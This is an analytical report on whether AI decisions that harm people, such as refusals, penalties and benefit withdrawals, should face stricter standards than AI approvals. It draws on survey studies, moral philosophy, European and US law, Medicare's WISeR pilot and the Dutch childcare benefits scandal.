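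*Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a December 2019 survey in which 2,143 people in the UK chose between pairs of systems for issuing work visas and residents' parking permits. The systems differed in how much of the decision an official made (from none to 75%), how accurate the algorithm was (80%, 90% or 99%), and whether people could appeal.

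People don't always want as much human control as they can get. Participants preferred the systems with the most human involvement for visas, and also for parking permits when location largely determined who qualified. But when permit officials had wide discretion to judge people's needs and caring responsibilities, participants preferred a system that left only a quarter of the decision to a human. Perhaps they feared favouritism, since a human with more discretion has more opportunity to help friends.

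Human involvement also mattered much less than accuracy and cost. A right of appeal and information about the algorithm increased support, but more human involvement did little to make up for an inaccurate or secretive system. Participants in Horvath and colleagues' experiment couldn't reject both systems, so it shows which safeguards they preferred but not how many they required. Both permits are also benefits that the state can refuse. A visa matters more than a parking space, so even a clear difference in how people responded to the two could reflect the stakes.

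*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* reports two German studies, with more than 3,000 participants, that did include an option to reject. People chose between two algorithms and no algorithm. The first study was about predicting burglaries, and the second added predicting skin cancer. The algorithms differed in how many cases they caught, what they cost, whether anyone could inspect how they worked and whether the people affected had a say in their design.

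On average, participants preferred a police algorithm to none once it predicted 10% of burglaries at a cost of €6 per household a year, even if it was completely opaque and nobody had been consulted. This is about the most direct measurement of a legitimacy threshold in the research. Allowing inspection of the algorithms was worth about as much to participants as catching another 4 in 100 cases when they caught few, and more than 6 in 100 when they caught most.

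These gains in effectiveness are not trivial, although the paper calls them small. Predicting 9% of burglaries instead of 5% almost doubles the number predicted. Detecting 91% of cancers instead of 85% reduces the number missed from 15 in every 100 to 9. People who give up transparency for such gains may still think it is important.

Participants made similar trade-offs for policing and cancer, but this is weak evidence that they required no more of a system that sends police to someone's street than of one that detects cancer. They were told only how many burglaries or cancers the algorithm would catch, not how many innocent residents the police would watch because of a false prediction. The studies therefore compared two ways of protecting people and left out most of the harm.

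*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) found a much stricter standard by asking 3,086 people in Germany directly about mistakes in judging borrowers, offenders, job applicants and healthy behaviour. Respondents would accept mistakes in only about 5% to 7% of cases, although they expected 20% to 30%. Yet participants in the burglary study preferred an algorithm that missed 90% of burglaries, which are harder to predict, to having no algorithm. The error rate people say they would accept in the abstract may be a poor guide to what they will accept when they see the alternatives.

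For every task except credit scoring, Rebitschek and colleagues asked some respondents about a computer program and others about a human expert. They found no consistent difference in how many mistakes people would accept from each. Two small differences hinted at a stricter standard for AI's harmful mistakes. Respondents accepted slightly fewer errors from a program that screened job applicants, and were stricter when it overlooked suitable people than when it passed unsuitable ones. They also seemed a little less accepting of a program than of an expert when it wrongly predicted that an offender would commit another crime.

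These differences were tiny, explaining at most about 1% of the variation in answers. They also depended on age. People over 29 would accept one or two more mistakes in every 100 from a human than from a program, while younger people would accept about four more from the program. For credit scoring, respondents were more willing to let an algorithm misjudge reliable borrowers than to let it miss people who wouldn't repay. We would expect the opposite if they were mainly worried about harm to the person being scored.

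### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

A safeguard can make people more comfortable without preventing any mistakes. Across Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's three scenarios, participants gave an average fairness rating of 4.84 when an official usually followed the algorithm and 4.89 when an official worked alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. An agency could therefore regain most of the perceived fairness it loses through automation by having someone check an occasional case, even if nearly all the algorithm's errors remain.

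People may lose this reassurance if they learn that the checks are failing. Wuttke and colleagues' warning about challenges described officials who had to sign every decision but were overworked and approved most of the AI's decisions without a proper review. The warning reduced trust to below the level for human administration, even though people also read about the gains in efficiency.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people often can't do the checking that such policies expect of them, partly because they lack time and tend to trust a computer's output too readily (automation bias). Reviewers can also overrule an algorithm for bad reasons. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite research on bail decisions in which people were more likely to depart from an algorithm's recommendation in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants and favored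 white ones. They also warn that people may adjust an algorithm's results to fit what they want to believe, which can make the final decisions less accurate.

A reviewer reduces errors only by correcting more wrong decisions than they spoil right ones. Let *e* be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then:

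errors after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the mistakes leaves 60. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, that adds 45 new mistakes. The number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 105, even though the reviewer corrected 40 and could cite each of them as evidence that the review works.

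Review helps only if the reviewer is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, where *e* is the AI's error rate. That threshold is 9 when the error rate is 10%, and 49 when it is 2%. The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for review to help, unless the reviewer has information that the system lacks.

An appeal can supply that knowledge. A claimant who reads that an agency refused them because of their income may notice that the figure is wrong and send in a payslip. Checking that figure is easier for a reviewer than searching hundreds of files for anything suspicious. An explanation helps in this way only if it includes the facts of the case, and an appeal helps only if people know about it and can afford to use it. Many people who are wrongly refused may never appeal, so a low number of successful appeals is weak evidence that a system rarely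 makes mistakes.

Some laws require human review, but reviewers may still miss what is wrong with a decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* proposes that US agencies let the public comment on an algorithm before they use it, as they already do for new regulations, and explain how they have responded. People could then ask how often reviewers correct the system's mistakes and how often they introduce new ones. Few participants in these experiments had either figure when they said that human involvement made the decision fairer.

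## Is a stricter standard for AI-imposed harms justified?

There are good moral reasons to be stricter about harms than about benefits, but most of them apply to human decision-makers too. An extra penalty for AI is justified only if AI has a particular problem that matters more when it allocates harms. The two best candidates are that nobody may be accountable for an AI's harmful decision, and that automation makes it easy to harm many people. An organisation can address both without returning every decision to a human.

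### Doing harm and allowing it

Philosophers disagree about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. In 1975, James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath, while Jones finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people think Jones is about as bad as Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die.

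The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several replies, including Warren Quinn's argument that the distinction affects how much justification an act needs, not how bad an unjustified act is. The police need less justification than a neighbour does to enter someone's home without permission, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad. Similarly, killing may need a far stronger justification than letting die, even if an unjustified killing is no worse than an unjustified failure to save someone. If Quinn is right, a tax office should require stronger evidence to impose a fine than to refuse a request for help, but people needn't condemn a mistaken fine more than an equally costly mistaken refusal.

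Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that imposing harm also needs a stronger justification than conferring a benefit. A rescuer may break an unconscious person's arm to prevent a greater harm, such as death, but not just to make the person better off. In Shiffrin's example, a rich man drops gold bars from a plane as gifts, and one breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be glad overall to have the gold, but the rich man has still wronged him. If a large benefit to the same person can't easily justify a harm, benefits to other people presumably can't either.

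Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reject this asymmetry. Suppose an agency's officials wrongly cut 30 payments a year and wrongly refuse 100 new claims, while an AI would wrongly cut 50 and refuse 40. If each mistake costs the person the same amount, the AI is better because it makes 90 mistakes instead of 130. Someone who counts a wrongful cut as more than three times as bad as a wrongful refusal should still prefer the officials. Baron criticized the do-no-harm principle for leading people to choose outcomes that they themselves consider worse, and choosing the officials here could be an example.

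A defender can reply that existing recipients, who face more wrongful cuts under the AI, have a legitimate complaint about being made worse off so that others can gain. That reply has less force if claimants don't know which group they will be in, since the change would then reduce everyone's risk. But neither side has given a reason to treat AI differently from human officials. If newly trained officials made 50 wrongful cuts and 40 wrongful refusals, the argument about doing and allowing harm would be the same, so anyone who would accept those officials but reject the AI needs another reason.

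### Compared with what?

A welfare agency can leave an eligible person without money by refusing a new claim or by withdrawing an existing payment. Whether each is a harm depends on the baseline, which is the situation we compare the person's own to. On the temporal account, people are harmed if they are worse off than before. On the counterfactual account, they are harmed if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been. A non-comparative account counts people as harmed if they are badly off, whatever the alternative. The table applies all three accounts to an eligible person.

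| | Worse off than before? | Worse off than otherwise? | Badly off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim refused, person can manage | No | Yes | No |
| Claim refused, person can't afford food | No | Yes | Yes |
| Payment withdrawn, person can manage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same, but an official would have withdrawn it anyway | Yes | No | No |

The counterfactual account, the most prominent of the three, counts a wrongful refusal as a harm, but it also seems to count too many other things as harms. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) discusses a case in which Batman means to give Robin some golf clubs, but tries them out and keeps them. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, yet few people would say he was harmed. The account also implies that an agency harms an ineligible applicant by correctly refusing them, since they would have been better off with the money.

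The last row shows a different problem that matters for automation. An agency could defend its AI's mistake by pointing out that an official would have made the same one, so the recipient is no worse off. Unruh objects to this kind of reasoning with the example of a man who breaks Tim's nose, which leaves Tim with a broken nose even though someone else would have broken it if the man hadn't.

The temporal account avoids both problems by counting the withdrawal as a harm and the refusal as a missed benefit. As Unruh points out, we ordinarily think that people have a claim to compensation for losses but usually not for missed benefits. But many people apply for welfare because they have just lost a job, and a refusal keeps them worse off for longer. Unruh gives a similar example of a doctor whose drug delays a patient's recovery. The patient is no worse than yesterday, but the harm is more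 severe because the illness lasts longer.

The temporal account also overlooks people who have always been badly off. Unruh therefore proposes a hybrid account, in which people suffer harm if they are badly off or worse off than before. On this view, someone who can't afford food after a refusal is in a harmed state, even though the agency took nothing from them. Whether the agency harmed them is a separate question about its responsibility for that state.

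Even withdrawing a payment might not count as doing harm. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a donor phones an attorney to cancel a direct debit, and a child who depended on the money starves. The donor has acted, but arguably has only allowed the child to die. An agency that stops a welfare payment could likewise claim that it only allowed harm. However, the donor was giving away their own money, while a welfare recipient may be legally entitled to the payment.

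For public payments, a better baseline is what the person is owed. By that baseline, an agency wrongs an eligible person whether it refuses the claim or cuts the payment, but doesn't wrong an ineligible person by refusing. This baseline is also harder to manipulate. If only withdrawals had to meet a stricter standard, an agency could avoid it by making recipients reapply every month and calling each withdrawal a refusal. But entitlement provides no baseline for discretionary benefits such as bonuses, which nobody is owed in advance.

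### Who answers for the decision?

Some philosophers think that harm by a machine, unlike harm by a human, may leave no one responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that people are responsible only for what they can control. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does if it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it is faulty. But a machine that keeps learning while in use can behave in ways that neither could predict. For example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building might strand an executive for half an hour and cause a costly missed meeting. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible, since it couldn't have predicted or prevented this.

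Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that we can't justly hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible. He also thinks that respect for an enemy requires someone to be answerable for the decision to kill them, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

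In reply, Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for a machine's actions in advance. This seems easier for welfare or lending than for war crimes. A minister or chief executive can promise that their organisation will explain mistakes, reverse them and pay compensation, even if nobody deserves punishment. They can also foresee much of what will go wrong. A bank may not know which reliable borrowers its model will refuse, but it can estimate how many and choose not to use the model.

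Having a human sign the decision may not be enough to make that person responsible for it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a planned tool in Nevada that would recommend whether to approve, deny or modify unemployment claims. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign the ruling if they agreed. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would know whom to blame, but a referee with five minutes might not learn enough about the case to have the control that Matthias thinks responsibility requires.

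In principle, the responsibility gap also applies to benefits. Matthias defines responsibility partly as being an appropriate target for resentment, gratitude, censure or praise, so a machine could leave people with nobody to thank as well as nobody to blame. But all four of his main examples are accidents or mistakes, and Sparrow's argument is only about killing. A borrower who is wrongly refused a loan needs somebody to explain the decision and correct it, while one who gets a loan loses little by having nobody to thank.

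The gap is therefore a reason to be stricter with an AI when it makes adverse decisions, including refusals and fines. How much stricter depends on who would otherwise decide. Large organisations can also divide a decision among so many people that none accepts the blame, and an AI with a clearly accountable owner may be better than that.

### A right to a human decision

Many governments, including the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States, have endorsed some right to have a human decide. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes three versions: a right to contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI decisions beforehand, and a right to live under laws that exclude machines from certain decisions.

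Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that demands for human involvement grow with the stakes, despite considerable evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. By contrast, Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so human failings alone don't show that a machine would do better. Their argument seems to apply equally to allocating benefits, such as scholarships, and harms, such as job losses.

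*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) gives the most detailed criticism. It covers state decisions that either give people benefits or coerce them. The table lists the main arguments for a right to a human decision and Huq's objections, and the last column shows whether each argument would also apply to benefits.

| Argument for a human | Huq's objection | Does it cover benefits too? |
|---|---|---|
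| Humans are more accurate | Machines often make fewer mistakes at suitable tasks | Yes |
| People want to take part in the decision | A hurried hearing before an official can be humiliating | Yes |
| People may know facts that the machine lacks | Review can add mistakes, and better data would help everyone | Yes, mainly after a refusal |
| The state should give reasons | Officials often give none | Yes, though losers need reasons more |
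| A human can show mercy | Nobody has a right to mercy | No |
| Human involvement limits the use of state power | Limits are not always good, and others may work better | Mostly harms |

Huq takes the argument about missing facts most seriously. In one case, Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake, and the error was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq still doubts that the natural remedy, a limited right to appeal to a human after an adverse decision, would reduce mistakes overall. People who don't qualify would appeal too, and reviewers would believe some of them. People with more money or education might be the most likely to appeal, and in a programme with a fixed budget, each undeserved successful appeal would take help from someone else.

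To support this, Huq cites what happened after the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom in 2005 to depart from sentencing guidelines. Differences between judges' sentences grew, and in some jurisdictions they almost doubled. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. However, this evidence is about judges' discretion over punishment. It doesn't show that officials can't correct a factual error, as the person who helped Taylor did when they recognised a mistaken identity.

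Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The machine would be trained on sound data and meet standards of due process, privacy and equality. Huq also argues that correcting individual cases can delay repairs to the whole system. But a later repair wouldn't house Taylor now, and an agency could correct her case and use it to find similar mistakes. The proposed right would cover grants as well as refusals, since a badly calibrated system can give scarce housing to the wrong people.

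The argument from mercy comes closest to applying only to harms, because mercy means sparing someone a punishment they deserve. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can demand it as a right. But a society may still be right to want officials who can show mercy. If so, something would be lost by replacing them with an AI that applies every penalty exactly, and there is no close equivalent to that loss when an AI awards bonuses.

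The argument about state power may be a better reason to treat AI-imposed harms as a special case. Automation makes state power cheaper to use, so the state is likely to use it more often. Suppose officials can investigate 1,000 people a year for benefit fraud and wrongly penalise 2% of them, which is 20 people. An AI that investigates 50,000 and wrongly penalises only 1% will penalise 500 innocent people, 25 times as many despite its lower error rate. Cheaper approvals, by contrast, mostly mean that more people get help sooner.

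This reason has limits too. The extra investigations may also recover a lot of stolen money, and Huq points out that whether friction is desirable depends on what the state is doing. A legal cap could limit the number of investigations more directly than a right that each person has to invoke. This objection to mass automated penalties also gives no reason to rate a single AI penalty as less fair than the same penalty from an official. Most experiments ask about that single-penalty comparison.

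### When should public opinion decide?

Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, but not moral legitimacy, which is whether a decision-maker has the right to decide and whether people ought to accept its decisions. People may support an unfair system or oppose a fair one. Public opinion can still matter morally, because people's reactions have consequences and citizens have some claim to decide how the state treats them.

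Even a mistaken objection to an AI system can be a reason to restrict the system if ignoring the objection would do enough damage. For example, if eligible people stop applying for help because they distrust an AI, the system fails them however accurate it is. Research associated with Tom Tyler suggests that people are more likely to obey the law after an official has heard their side, although Huq notes that other researchers have recently challenged the evidence.

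Distress can also be a reason for a stricter standard. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) gives the example of organ waiting lists. Doctors commonly give priority to the sickest patients, even though transplanting healthier patients earlier might produce better results overall. Passing over the sickest would make people feel that society could abandon them, and Das reports that this feeling is considered harmful in itself. The fear can count against the policy even if people misjudge their chances.

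Sometimes the restriction does too much harm. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. It returned the decisions to people, who found defective pipes far less often. Residents had good reason to distrust the authorities after the city's water crisis. But the change probably left some households waiting longer for safe pipes, and their interest in clean water should count for more than other people's discomfort with an algorithm. The city could have tried to address the objection in a less harmful way, for instance by publishing the tool's results or by checking a sample of the homes it passed over.

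The harm done by giving in to a mistaken objection also depends on what the AI does. If officials take back the job of imposing fines, the main drawbacks may be delay and some uncollected money, but if they take back approving emergency payments, eligible people may go hungry while they wait. So a mistaken objection may be a good enough reason to restrict automated penalties but not automated help, even if the AI is equally accurate at both.

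Public acceptance deserves less weight when it rests on a false belief, as when people accept an AI's refusal because they wrongly assume the AI is neutral. It also deserves less weight when the people who accept a system don't expect it to harm them. Dong and colleagues found that people who had never claimed welfare overestimated how willing claimants would be to use an AI, so a majority in favour can include many people who have misjudged claimants' views.

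Acceptance can also reflect prejudice. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle decided which patients would receive dialysis, relying heavily on judgments of their social worth, particularly their economic status. Das uses the case to warn that an AI trained on people's preferences could perpetuate such injustices. If most residents of a city approved of an AI putting poorer patients last, their approval would make the policy easier to carry out, but it would not justify the policy to those patients.

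## Should automated systems be allowed to grant but not to refuse?

Under grant-only automation, a system may approve a case by itself but must pass every possible refusal to a person. This is a sensible default when there is enough money for everyone who qualifies. It works less well with a fixed budget, because each mistaken approval leaves less for other applicants. It also protects people only at the final decision, and an automated system can do a lot of damage before then. Several American states now require health insurers to follow a similar rule, while European law mostly treats automated approvals and refusals alike.

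### Europe's rules on automated decisions

The idea of restricting automated refusals more than automated approvals is older than modern AI. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions that a computer made alone by evaluating things such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. In the text published by Better Regulation, one exception, for contracts, let a company automate such a decision if it satisfied the person's request or had suitable measures to protect their interests. A bank could therefore approve a loan automatically without further safeguards, but to refuse one automatically it needed a safeguard, such as a chance for the applicant to put their side.

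The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, dropped this distinction. Its Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2024) explains that such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let people ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision, whether the answer was yes or no. Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* gives examples of both benefits and harms, including credit, university places and fines.

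According to *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Article 22 on its face protects people better than Article 15 did. But approvals and refusals still differ in practice, since hardly anyone contests an approval.

Germany kept part of the old distinction for insurance. Section 37 of its data protection act lets an insurer decide automatically if it fulfils the person's request (in English on DSGVO-Portal as *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). Suppose a motorist damages someone's car and the owner claims €800 from the motorist's insurer. The owner has no contract with that insurer, so the GDPR's exception for contracts may not apply. Section 37 allows the insurer's software to pay the full €800, but not to pay €500 and refuse the rest. Under a separate exception, software applying binding rules on medical fees may refuse part of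 a claim as long as the person can turn to a human.

German insurers find even this too narrow. *Evaluation of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by their association GDV, argues that Article 22's exceptions don't suit a mass-market business. It proposes replacing the ban with openness about automated decisions and detailed information for customers who ask.

A company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a human sign off at the end. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores and left the lending decisions to banks. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can count as an automated decision if the bank's decision depends decisively on it. According to Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it first.

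These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, complained that it would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. A draft compromise among the member states then left that change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that by June 2026 negotiators had a provisional deal on the AI half of the package but not on the data protection half.

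### American health insurers

The clearest rules against automated refusals concern prior authorisation, an insurer's advance approval for a treatment. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, forbids an AI to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so. The ban doesn't mention approvals, but the next sentence of the law reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a professional, which a cautious insurer might read as covering approvals too.

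California already applied the same asymmetry to people. Under the older part of the statute, ordinary staff could approve a request, but only a qualified clinician could deny or modify one. The new law in effect treats software like ordinary staff, so it is poor evidence that legislators hold AI to a special standard for harms.

Washington's law is the most explicit example of letting automated systems grant requests but not refuse them. According to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), health plans may use AI to process and approve requests under certain conditions, but a licensed provider must review a request before the plan can deny it as medically unnecessary. Seven states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The table compares some of these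 laws with California's.

| State | Main restriction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | AI may not deny, delay or modify care | In force |
| Washington | AI may not be the only means of denying, delaying or modifying care | In force since June |
| Iowa | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request | In force since July |
| Colorado | A professional must review a denial before it goes out | Starts January 2027 |
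| Utah | A refusal must rest on the reviewer's independent medical judgment | Starts January 2027 |
| Georgia | AI may not be the sole basis for any coverage decision | Starts January 2027 |

Georgia's law prohibits AI alone from deciding either approvals or refusals. It also requires a licensed provider to review and approve any refusal.

The phrase "sole basis" still allows AI to play a large part in refusals. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* lets an AI do the initial review, so a clinician may open a file that already contains AI-generated reasons for refusal. Utah's rule is stronger because it requires independent judgment. Oklahoma considered a bill that would require a human review but not necessarily an independent one, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

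By contrast, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that seeks to override most state laws on AI, according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and the states continued to legislate.

### Medicare's pilot

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, requires human review of refusals in WISeR, an AI pilot that began in six states on January 1, 2026. Private technology companies review requests for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine. The May 2026 version of the *WISeR Participant Guide*, issued by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, allows a company to refuse a request for failing the coverage criteria only after a clinician has reviewed it and confirmed that it fails them. The guide sets no such condition for approvals.

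Requests can also fail for administrative reasons. If a request has an invalid patient number, a company can dismiss it without considering whether the patient needs the treatment. A doctor can skip prior authorisation and bill Medicare after treating the patient, but Medicare refuses to pay if the doctor doesn't then supply the medical records within 45 days. A rule about refusals therefore protects people only from what it defines as a refusal, and an agency could get around it by rejecting more requests as incomplete.

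The companies also earn money by refusing requests, because they receive a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't meet its criteria. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several limits on this incentive. A company loses its payment if the refusal is overturned on appeal, gets only one payment per patient for each service, and must pay for reviewing every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and cuts payments for inaccurate or late ones. But a company keeps its payment for a wrongful refusal that nobody challenges.

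The first months went badly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, when the target was three days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. In April, hospitals in Washington reported in a survey that approval alone now took four to eight weeks, for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. The survey covered only 16 hospitals, and the companies blamed most of the trouble on a rushed start.

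The evidence of harm to patients is less clear. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that some doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous". *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) cites denials of care and reports of harm in about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing. Hanson points out that the letters from CMS don't establish that anyone lost care they needed. They also don't show how many of the delays came from the AI, the clinicians or faulty websites.

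WISeR also differs from most proposals for grant-only automation because doctors did not previously need advance permission for most of these procedures. An automatic approval in a welfare office can save an applicant weeks of waiting for an official, whereas in WISeR it mostly leaves the patient where they would have been without the pilot. The pilot was still running in November 2026, but its funding depended on a temporary spending law that was due to expire on December 11.

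### Visas and welfare

Canada's immigration department has used a version of grant-only automation for visitor visas since 2018, first for online applications from China and India and later for those from anywhere outside Canada. Software sorts the applications by how complicated they look. In routine cases, it can find the applicant eligible, but an officer still checks for problems such as a criminal record and makes the final decision. All other applications go to an officer for a full assessment. The software can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

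A system that can only grant applications can still be unfair. Software that learns from past approvals will tend to approve applicants who resemble those officers approved before. Other applicants aren't refused automatically, but they wait longer, and an officer who knows how the sorting works may assume from the start that something is wrong with their case.

The EU's AI Act classes an AI as high-risk if a public authority uses it to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The same duties, including human oversight, therefore apply whether the AI grants benefits or takes them away. Only some remedies depend on the outcome. For instance, the Act gives people a right to an explanation if they think a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, which few people will think of an approval.

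The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission's package proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The duties would have been useful in the Netherlands a decade earlier.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands could claim an allowance that covered much of the cost of childcare. The tax office paid it in advance, based on what parents expected to earn and spend, and corrected the amount later. The allowance was therefore easy to claim, but parents could later be told to repay large sums. In 2013 the Dutch press reported that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits fraudulently, and politicians demanded tougher checks.

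From that year the tax office gave each application a risk score, using a model trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. For part of the period, not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Amnesty International, which investigated the model in 2021, found that officials weren't told why a family had scored highly, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the score.

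Human fraud teams also brought many families under suspicion by investigating childcare agencies and treating all the parents who used them as suspects. In 2014, for example, the tax office stopped payments to about 300 families who used the same agency in Eindhoven. The scandal was therefore not purely a failure of AI, and some of the worst treatment would have happened without the model.

Parents under suspicion had to prove, sometimes several years later, that they had been entitled to the money. The tax office read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had failed to pay a small part of their own share of the costs, or couldn't produce a document, could lose the allowance for the entire year. If a family received €10,000 and couldn't show that it had paid the last €300 of its share, the tax office could demand all €10,000 back. Debts of tens of thousands of euros were common. Parents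 whom the tax office classed as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders usually couldn't repay in affordable instalments, and families lost their homes, jobs and relationships.

The courts upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when the country's highest administrative court abandoned it. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax office had processed data on nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and a parliamentary committee concluded that officials, ministers, legislators and judges had all failed the parents. The government resigned in January 2021. It promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent and has since recognised about 40,000 of them. The tax office stopped using the model, and parliament changed the law so that officials could reclaim a proportionate amount and make exceptions for hardship.

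A rule that only banned automated refusals might not have prevented any of this, because the model selected people for investigation and an official then handled each case. The official had a file flagged as suspicious with no reasons given, the parent carried the burden of proof, and the law turned a small error into a huge debt. To protect parents in that position, a rule would also have to cover selection for investigation and limit what an agency may take back after an honest mistake.

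### Checking 3,100 of 10,000 claims

An invented example shows the effect grant-only automation can have when the AI makes the decisions. An agency receives 10,000 claims, 7,000 of them valid. Its AI wrongly refuses 4% of the valid claims (280) and wrongly approves 6% of the invalid ones (180). It also correctly refuses 2,820 invalid claims, so it refuses 3,100 in total.

The agency can check 3,100 claims. This example assumes its reviewers catch 70% of the wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals among the claims they check, and never overturn a correct decision. The agency could check every refusal, as grant-only automation requires, a random sample of all claims, or a random sample of approvals.

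| Claims checked | Wrongful refusals left | Wrongful approvals left | Total errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 180 | 460 |
| All 3,100 refusals | 84 | 180 | 264 |
| 3,100 random claims | 219 | 141 | 360 |
| 3,100 random approvals | 280 | 123 | 403 |

Checking the refusals leaves the fewest errors, so it is the best option even if a wrongful refusal is no worse than a wrongful approval. A reviewer is more likely to find an error in a refusal, because about 9% of the refusals are wrong, compared with 2.6% of the approvals. The random check would be better only if a wrongful approval did about three and a half times as much damage as a wrongful refusal.

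Real reviewers also make mistakes, though. If they also overturn 5% of the correct decisions they see, checking the refusals still reduces errors from 460 with no checks to 405, but the random check increases them to 508.

The result depends on most claims being valid. If only 3,000 of the 10,000 were valid, the same AI would wrongly refuse 120 people and wrongly approve 420. Less than 2% of its refusals would be wrong, compared with almost 13% of its approvals. The agency would have to check 6,700 refusals to correct only 84 errors. It might still check them all if a refusal could leave someone without food, but it could no longer justify the policy by the number of mistakes.

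### Rubber stamps and slow refusals

The 70% is the most doubtful assumption, because reviewers often trust a computer too much. If they caught only 10% of the wrongful refusals, 252 would remain and the agency would have paid for 3,100 checks to correct 28 mistakes. Grant-only automation may encourage such trust, since reviewers know that any file they receive is one the AI wouldn't approve.

An agency can hide that signal by mixing in some claims that the AI would have approved. Adding 310 of them would increase the reviewers' work by 10% and let the agency estimate roughly how often the AI approves invalid claims. Reviewers could record their own decision before they see the AI's. The agency could also add test files it knows are valid and count how many the reviewers approve. California's law adds some personal accountability by requiring a refusal sent to a doctor to include the name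 and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. None of this will help much if reviewers have five minutes per file or their employer profits from refusals, so the design also has to address their workload and pay.

Delay is harder to fix. If the agency can check 155 files a day, the 3,100 possible refusals will take 20 working days. The 6,900 people the AI approves get their money at once, while the 280 valid claimants it would have refused wait up to four weeks. An agency that never reviewed its difficult files could leave people without money even though its AI had refused nobody.

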